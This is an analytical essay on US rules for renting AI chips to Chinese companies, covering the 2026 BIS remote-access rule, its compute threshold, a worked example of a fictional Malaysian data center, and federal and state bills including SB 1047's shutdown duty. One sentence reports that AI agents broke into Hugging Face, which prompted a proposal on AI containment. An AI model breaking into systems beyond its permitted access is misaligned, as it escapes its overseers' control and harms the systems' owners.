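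The threshold is far below the number of chips a frontier developer uses. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for each chip, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. But training a good model can take much less computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips. At the same rate, 760 chips would finish in about five months. BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models, which takes fewer chips at a time than training them.

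However, TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for a year would use 6.1 million chip-hours, more than twice DeepSeek's figure, and its provider would need no license. A company that rented 800 for a day would use 19,200 chip-hours and cross the threshold. A limit on total computation, such as Egan and Heim proposed, would have covered the first company but not the second.

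BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers," which share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between connected buildings. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing they supply to Chinese customers separate. The firm expects the threshold and how computing power is added up to be major subjects in the public comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027.

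### The exemption for recommender systems

Section 744.24 does not apply to "commercial recommender systems," which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to Chinese retailers and social media companies, which can need thousands of chips to serve customers abroad.

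It also depends on what the customer is running, which a cloud company does not normally see. The classifiers that Rahman and Tajdari tested would not be enough to determine this, because developers train recommender systems too. A retailer could use the same chips to recommend shoes during the day and train a language model at night. An operator will probably have to rely on the customer's written assurance, backed by a right to inspect or suspend the account if something looks wrong.

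### Existing services and the five added countries

A data center that supplied a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies before the rule appeared has 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Because BIS wrote "obtain," an operator that applies in December could still miss the deadline if officials decide slowly. An operator that continues without a license would "face future export restrictions."

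The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS believes these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, in which a buyer passes chips on to someone who could not have bought them. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

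Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt from this second requirement if the shipments are reported. Morrison Foerster notes that whoever exports or transfers the chips must file the reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption does not cover section 744.24, so an American cloud company can stock a data center in Malaysia without a license for that country but still needs a license to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of that capacity to Chinese companies.

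### One data center's checks

Selat Cloud, a fictional company owned by Malaysian investors, has 5,000 H100s in Johor. The last column of the table shows how the company would probably treat each of its four large customers.

| Customer | H100s rented | What Selat Cloud finds | Does the customer count toward the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank | 400 | Headquarters in Kuala Lumpur, no Chinese owners | No |
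| A chatbot startup | 500 | Headquarters in Singapore, founded in 2023, ultimate parent in Hangzhou | Yes |
| A robotics company | 300 | Headquarters in Shenzhen | Yes |
| An online retailer | 900 | Headquarters in Shanghai, uses the chips to recommend products | No, if the system qualifies for the exemption |

The bank and the robotics company are easy to vet. The startup gave a Singapore address and has a Singaporean chief executive, so a check of the address alone would have missed its owner. Its founding date, a year after the United States restricted chip sales to China, is one of the warning signs in BIS's 2025 guidance. Selat Cloud asks for a chart of the startup's shareholders, compares it with Singapore's business register and finds a holding company whose parent is in Hangzhou.

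The parent's location matters here, not the nationality of the people involved. A company headquartered in Toronto would not be Chinese for this purpose even if a Chinese citizen founded and owned it. By contrast, the 2024 cloud proposal would have required providers to identify the individuals who owned at least 25% of a foreign customer.

The startup and the robotics company together rent 800 chips:

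800 × 15,800 = 12,640,000 TPP

That is above the threshold if BIS adds the two customers' totals together. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. Counted separately, the startup would have 7.9 million TPP and the robotics company 4.7 million, and Selat Cloud would need no license for either. The word "aggregate" suggests adding them, and a careful operator would do so until BIS clarifies the rule.

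Selat Cloud can now either seek a license by February 17 or take back 41 chips, which would leave 759 H100s, or just under 12,000,000 TPP. Taking back the chips is cheap but leaves almost no margin. A dozen small accounts whose owners turn out to be Chinese could push the total back over 12,000,000, so Selat Cloud has to check its small business customers as well as its large ones.

Selat Cloud then asks the retailer to confirm in writing what its 900 chips do. The exemption might not cover any that run a shopping assistant built on a large language model. Selat Cloud also has a contract with a Singapore reseller and needs the names of the reseller's largest customers, because the rule covers indirect access. If Selat Cloud has a second site in Indonesia that shares work with the Johor site, it must include the Indonesian site's Chinese customers.

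Selat Cloud wants to buy 1,000 B200s. The seller needs a license because the chips are going to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia. The seller will also ask about Selat Cloud's tenants, and it has a strong reason to press for good answers because it could face penalties for a sale it should have questioned.

These checks are narrower than the ones Commerce proposed in 2024, which would have applied to every foreign account at an American provider. But the consequence is more severe, because Selat Cloud cannot supply the computing power without permission. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would have reported a foreign customer's large training run, but the run could have gone ahead.

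### Data centers and dangers outside the rule

BIS describes the data centers as "wherever located" in one passage and as "overseas" or "foreign" in others. The narrower description better fits section 744.24, which applies when a company exports chips, reexports them or transfers them within a foreign country. The section does not cover trucking chips from a warehouse in Texas to a data center in Virginia. It also does not cover a later change in how someone uses them there, because an in-country transfer by definition takes place within a foreign country. "Wherever located" therefore seems to cover all foreign countries, including close allies such as Japan.

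A Chinese company can still rent 10,000 chips in Virginia without its provider needing a license under this section. Older export controls on support for foreign military intelligence and weapons programs would still apply, but they depend on what the customer is doing. The 2024 cloud proposal would have covered such rentals through identity checks and reports. Without it, the new rule gives Chinese companies a reason to move their work from Malaysia to the United States. American officials might accept that, because the government can subpoena a provider in Virginia or impose a new rule on it at any time. But not covering rentals in the United States leaves a large gap in a measure meant to limit the models Chinese companies can train.

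The rule governs who uses the chips but sets no standard for how well data centers protect the models they store. If Selat Cloud rented only to Malaysian banks, it would satisfy section 744.24 even with unlocked doors and outdated software. The Diffusion Rule would have required security measures from companies that wanted large numbers of chips, but BIS abolished most of that rule in the same document.

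The rule gives critical infrastructure little direct protection. BIS lists "targeted cyber-disruption" among the dangers of letting hostile countries use advanced AI. But a hacker who rents ten servers to attack a hospital would be far below the rule's threshold, and the rule places no requirements on hospitals or power companies. It might reduce attacks by a foreign state that needed several hundred advanced chips to develop its own hacking model.

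### The authority behind the rule and the penalties

BIS issued the rule under ECRA, the statute behind its earlier chip controls. ECRA lets the Secretary of Commerce control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, whether by American or foreign persons. An advanced American chip remains under US jurisdiction after it leaves the country, so a Malaysian company with no American office, staff or customers can have duties under US law because it has such chips.

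ECRA is a firmer legal basis for customer checks than IEEPA or the DPA because it requires no declared emergency and does not expire. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce also cited the act as its authority to skip advance notice and comment.

ECRA covers items and certain activities of Americans, such as helping foreign weapons programs, but it does not mention renting out computing power. This limit explains why the rule is tied to the chip. A challenger could argue that BIS is using the chip as a pretext to regulate a service that it had said for 17 years was outside its rules, and that the House would have had little reason to pass a bill on remote access if BIS already had the power to regulate it.

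BIS has a good answer, since the statute treats a change in an item's end use as a transfer, and the old opinions concerned the service, not the uses for which exporters may sell chips. Both opinions also predate ECRA. This reasoning works only for chips abroad, and the challenger's argument would be much stronger for a data center in the United States.

Violators face ECRA's penalties, which include prison for willful violations and a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. That value is unclear when an operator rents out chips it already owns. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, Selat Cloud's 800 chips are worth $24 million, so the maximum fine would be $48 million if BIS counted the value of the hardware. If BIS instead counted 90 days of rent at $2 per chip-hour, the transaction would be worth about $3.5 million and the maximum fine would be about $6.9 million.

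Losing its chip supply would probably hurt a foreign company more than a fine would. BIS can put an operator on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to it. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. A government in Southeast Asia therefore has a reason to supervise the data centers on its territory, although it never agreed to the rule.

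### The dispute over past rentals

BIS also made assertions about the legal status of deployments at data centers that had served Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable." They matter because the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, and operators had built data centers on the understanding that they could rent to Chinese customers.

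BIS presents section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls." It says companies already needed a license to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China, which sounds broader than exporting to them. If a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 chips in 2025 and dedicated them all to one Chinese tenant, BIS could argue that the tenant was the real end user and that the seller needed a license from the start.

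The operator would reply that BIS had twice said that providing computing power was outside the regulations, and that the government should not punish a company for relying on its published position. This argument is persuasive for an ordinary cloud company with many tenants, but weaker if the tenant chose the chips, paid for them in advance and controlled who could enter the building, because the operator then looks more like a buyer acting for the tenant.

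BIS's transition terms also support the operators. BIS gave existing services 90 days to obtain a license and threatened those that did not with future restrictions. If it had believed that all such rentals were already illegal, it would have had little reason to offer a grace period.

### Objections from industry, security experts and other governments

The rule's authorship drew immediate criticism. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), stated that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted the rule and directed its release. Stan quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule is probably still valid, because Commerce issued it under its own authority. But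 BIS staff will have to answer thousands of questions about how a text drafted by other officials applies to linked data centers and recommender systems.

The unusual authorship reflected a quarrel inside the administration. The Associated Press reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticized Commerce for being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the same concern could affect which licenses BIS grants under section 744.24, since case-by-case review lets officials approve more of them during trade talks.

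Cloud companies will probably complain most about the cost of tracing every customer's owners to apply a threshold of a few hundred chips. Large operators already screen customers against sanctions lists and can add a question about the ultimate parent company. Small operators may refuse Chinese customers altogether, including those whose work is harmless and well below the threshold. Egan and Heim had warned against a blanket ban because customers who cannot rent American chips may turn to other suppliers. The threshold partly addresses this concern by exempting small rentals.

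Security experts had worried that Chinese companies could also order advanced chips directly from manufacturers. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) reported McGuire's point that the May guidance did not make clear whether BIS was enforcing its rule on orders from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. BIS published that rule the day after the Diffusion Rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The rule requires extra checks on the companies that design chips. The November rule partly addresses this problem. Manufacturers must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips, and BIS reduced the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in places that need a license.

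EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened to respond if the United States acted alone on remote access. Singapore and Malaysia have been more cooperative. According to the Associated Press, Singapore had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia's trade ministry said the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls." BIS will need their help, because Malaysian investigators can uncover a false shareholder chart in Johor much more easily than officials in Washington can.

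## What statutes require and what Congress and the states have proposed

The November 2026 export rule applies to data centers abroad because they use American chips. For data centers in the United States, the closest equivalents are a 2022 statute on reporting cyber incidents and the security terms in government contracts. Most of these requirements cover AI only because it runs on the same machines as other software.

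### Reporting cyber incidents

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. Covered companies will have 72 hours to report a substantial incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The 72 hours start when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and the 24 hours start with the payment.

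The act left CISA to define who must report. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 companies, made up of those in 16 critical infrastructure sectors that exceed the federal size limit for a small business, plus some smaller ones. Cloud companies belong to the information technology sector. The size limit for firms that rent out computing was then $40 million in annual revenue, so CoreWeave would have to report, while a small web host might not.

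If thieves broke into a cloud company's storage and copied a developer's model weights, the cloud company would have to report a substantial loss of confidentiality, just as it would if they had copied a bank's payroll records. The developer might also have to report, because the act specifically mentions break-ins that happen through a compromised cloud provider. If a criminal instead rented the company's servers and used them to attack a hospital, the hospital would report the attack, but the cloud company probably would not have to, because nobody had broken into its systems.

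The act sets no security standard and imposes no fine for a late report. If a company does not report, CISA can ask for information, then issue a subpoena, and then refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can take the company to court.

None of this is in force until CISA's final rule takes effect. The act's deadline for the rule passed in October 2025. A lapse in funding for the Department of Homeland Security then delayed public meetings until June 2026, and CISA aimed to issue the rule in September. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, wrote early that month that the rule "may finally be taking shape." CISA has since sent it to the White House budget office, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The rule was still awaiting review on November 10, when Mascellino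 (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that CISA had added questions about attackers' techniques to its existing incident reporting form.

### Security terms for clouds that serve the government

Congress wrote FedRAMP, the security program for clouds that serve federal agencies, into law in 2022. The statute applies to agencies, and companies take on duties under it by seeking agencies' business. The Defense Department adds its own requirements, which get stricter as the data become more sensitive. These also affect clouds that have no contract with the department, because a defense contractor that keeps sensitive military information in another company's cloud must choose one that meets FedRAMP's "Moderate" standard or an equivalent.

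*Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reported in October that similar rules for contractors across the government were near completion. They would require contractors to follow standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and report breaches within 72 hours. The rules cover "controlled unclassified information," which is sensitive but not secret.

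These standards protect a model only if it is in the government-approved part of a provider's cloud, which large providers usually keep separate from their commercial service. A developer can therefore train a frontier model in the same provider's commercial data centers without any of the federal terms applying.

The defense authorization act for 2026 comes closer to imposing a security duty for AI. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the act as promoting rapid AI adoption while recognizing the technology's risks. Section 1513 directs the Defense Department to develop physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI it acquires, covering model weights and threats such as theft and tampering, and to include them in its contracts. The standards are meant for companies that store or host such AI as well as those that build it.

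| Measure | Does it concern AI? | When it binds a cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 incident reporting act | Only by chance | Once the final rule takes effect, if the company is covered |
| FedRAMP | Only by chance | When it serves federal agencies |
| Defense cloud requirements | Only by chance | When it holds defense data |
| Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act | Yes | Once the standards are in its contract |

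*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would direct the Department of Defense to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors. The bill's guidance for those contractors would be voluntary.

### The Remote Access Security Act

ECRA lets Commerce control exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Virginia, none of these occurs. The House's *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the list. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), BIS could then require licenses for remote access to controlled items and penalize companies that provide it without a license.

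The bill would give BIS a power but not require the agency to use it. Cloud companies would have no new duty under the bill until BIS wrote a rule.

An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 and died in the Senate. Lawler tried again on January 12, 2026, under a procedure for bills with broad support that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill passed 369 to 22.

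Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill in December 2025. McCormick's office stressed in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that ECRA does not explicitly address remote access. In a February letter, *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Senate leaders to prioritize the bill so that BIS could fully enforce export controls. The think tank IAPS also supported the idea, but warned in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

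The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. At the end of July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) still described it as moving through Congress. The bill will expire if the Senate has not passed it when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### What the bill would add to the November rule

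BIS has now done much of what the bill's supporters wanted for data centers abroad, but nothing about those in the United States. The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centers in the United States (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). ByteDance accounts for most of that. The center estimates that the company will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American providers by the end of 2026, though the figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to 200,000.

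At the B200's rating of about 36,000 TPP, the central estimate comes to:

60,000 × 36,000 ≈ 2.2 billion TPP

That is about 180 times the threshold in the November rule. Even the low estimate of 10,000 chips would be 30 times the threshold, so a provider abroad would need a license unless the chips ran recommender systems.

Domestic rentals may be less worrying than that comparison suggests. Rogelberg notes that some of the chips may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance keeps a 19.9% stake. Rogelberg also cites the Carnegie Endowment's view that Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. But under current law, BIS could not easily require a license for the rental.

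The bill would also strengthen the rule abroad by giving BIS express power over remote access, which would largely end the argument that BIS is using chips as a pretext to regulate a service.

A narrower provision may pass first. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act and two other export bills to the annual defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also includes language, backed by McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centers. As described, that language would not cover rentals in the United States.

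Another of the three, the Chip Security Act, would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Nvidia already announced on November 30 that it would contractually require neoclouds outside the United States to adopt software that can track its chips for government audits.

The package has opponents in the United States and China. In July, Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. In November, Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should leave chip controls out of the defense bill to avoid harming the American chip industry.

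For American data centers, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud providers voluntarily report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Permission can matter even without a duty, because a provider that volunteers a customer's records today risks violating the Stored Communications Act. The bill would reduce that risk only if its permission overrides the older law.

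### Federal bills on frontier AI

Congress has come closest to imposing a general duty on American compute providers with a framework that four senators, including Mitt Romney and Jack Reed, published in April 2024. It would require companies that sell or rent large amounts of AI hardware to vet their customers and report large purchases or uses to a federal oversight body. A bill based on the framework was introduced in December 2024 but expired without a vote when that Congress ended two weeks later.

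The leading AI bills of 2026 focus on developers. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate by September. One of the most prominent is the FRONTIER Act, which House members drew from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The bill proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Google would have to comply as a developer, but a neocloud that only rents out chips would not.

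Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A containment duty could affect cloud companies indirectly. Developers often run tests on rented machines, and a developer that had to isolate a test would need its cloud provider to block the machines' internet access. The provider would owe that service to the developer under a contract, not to the government.

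The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, also deals with models and their evaluators. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress. None of the draft's reported terms would require a cloud company to check customers or report training runs. Enforcing a court order to block a model might still require a cloud company's help, since the company controls the machines.

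### California's SB 1047

California's legislature went further than Congress when it passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill, by Senator Scott Wiener, is best known for the safety duties it would have placed on developers, but one section applied to anyone operating a computing cluster. The bill defined such clusters much as Executive Order 14110 had, with the same threshold of 10^20 operations per second.

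The duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model," which at first meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The operator needed written procedures to:

- establish who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the computing for
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and check again before each later use on that scale
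- keep the internet addresses and times of the customer's log-ins
- hold records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request
- be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models

Tejo Labs' 30-day contract for 120,000 chips, worth about $173 million, would have met both tests. The same contract with an American company would also have met them, because a state does not need a foreign threat to regulate business. The operator would have had to report the contract only if the attorney general asked.

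SB 1047's shutdown requirement was practical for compute providers because it applied to the customer's machines as a whole, so the operator would not have had to find one model among many jobs. But a shutdown could have harmed hospitals that depended on a model running on those machines. The bill would have required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure before shutting down a model, but it did not include the same requirement for cluster operators.

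The penalties were light for companies of this size. An operator faced up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Under Commerce's proposal of the same year, failing to report the Tejo Labs contract could have brought a fine of up to $346 million. The section might also have conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure to both state and federal officials. A state cannot make an exception to a federal law.

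Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their cost and size. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI was developing.

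The veto message's objection about size also applies to the cluster section, though the message did not single that section out. Operators would not have had to question a criminal who rented eight chips to run an open model. The checks would have been more useful for identifying who trains the largest models.

### Later state laws and the federal override

A year after the veto, California enacted SB 53, a lighter law that applies to frontier developers. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights, and all frontier developers must report serious safety incidents. SB 53 dropped the customer checks and the shutdown duty for cluster operators. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also regulates developers and places neither duty on cluster operators. Either law can cover Amazon or Microsoft for training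 a large enough model, but not for renting out chips.

Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act moves in the opposite direction by requiring any state restriction on the private use of computing for lawful purposes to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Customer checks like California's might fail this demanding test. When AI controls critical infrastructure, the Act requires a risk management policy from whoever deploys the system, but not from the data center.

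President Trump and some Republicans in Congress want a federal law that would override state AI laws. The Senate kept a moratorium on state AI laws out of the 2025 tax bill, and negotiators left a similar proposal out of the annual defense bill that December, MeriTalk reported. President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override them. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

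In his order, President Trump told the advisers not to propose overriding state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure," apart from general permitting reforms. This exemption for state laws was probably meant for those on land, water and electricity, but read literally, it might also protect a state law requiring cluster operators to check their customers.

A federal override of state AI laws would have little immediate effect on compute providers, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act put no duties on operators of computing clusters. But if Congress barred all state regulation of frontier AI without putting any duty on compute providers itself, California could not bring back the checks in SB 1047. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, though the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

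### Whether Congress should write the duties

Supporters of legislation can point out that Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months and Executive Order 14141 about six. Data centers take years to plan, so a company has little reason to redesign one for a requirement that may not outlast the administration.

A statute's permanence can also be a drawback. The Stored Communications Act is the main legal obstacle to the reports on foreign training runs that Commerce proposed in 2024. Congress wrote it 40 years ago, long before anyone rented chips by the hour. Some statutory powers are temporary, though. The power BIS used to survey AI developers will expire on December 11 unless Congress renews it.

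Defenders of executive action usually argue first that it is faster. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and the Senate had still not passed it by the summer, while BIS's rule took effect three days after filing. But BIS could move that fast because ECRA exempts it from the usual notice and comment. Legislation can also be slow to take effect after it passes. The duty in the incident reporting act was still not in effect more than four years after Congress passed it. Lawmakers who want speed would have to allow an interim rule or write the basic duty so that it applies without a rule.

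Technology also changes faster than Congress amends laws. A threshold of 10^26 operations, which looked high in 2023, is much easier to reach today. The usual answer is to put the duty in the statute and let an agency adjust the numbers, as SB 1047 would have done from 2027. This works only if Congress is clear about what it delegates, because since 2024 the Supreme Court has told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. The IAPS complaint about the Senate bill's definition of cloud services illustrates the risk, because an agency with the power to adjust numbers still cannot easily cover a kind of service that Congress left out.

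The case for legislation seems strongest for duties toward American customers, because neither IEEPA nor ECRA was written to support such duties. Congress could create the duty, attach penalties large enough to matter to Amazon, and specify which customer records the government may see and when it needs a warrant.

The need for secrecy is a better argument for leaving the rules to the executive. A published test of a model's hacking abilities could help attackers, and customers could use a provider's list of warning signs to avoid detection. Officials need to keep such details confidential, but they can do so under a public law. Judges review classified evidence in private in some national security cases, and CIRCIA exempts companies' incident reports from public disclosure.

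A statute does not guarantee court review, however. The Remote Access Security Act would put the new power inside ECRA, which exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the usual review. Unless Congress added a right of appeal to the bill, a cloud company that lost a large customer because BIS refused a license would have almost as little recourse as a chip exporter has now.
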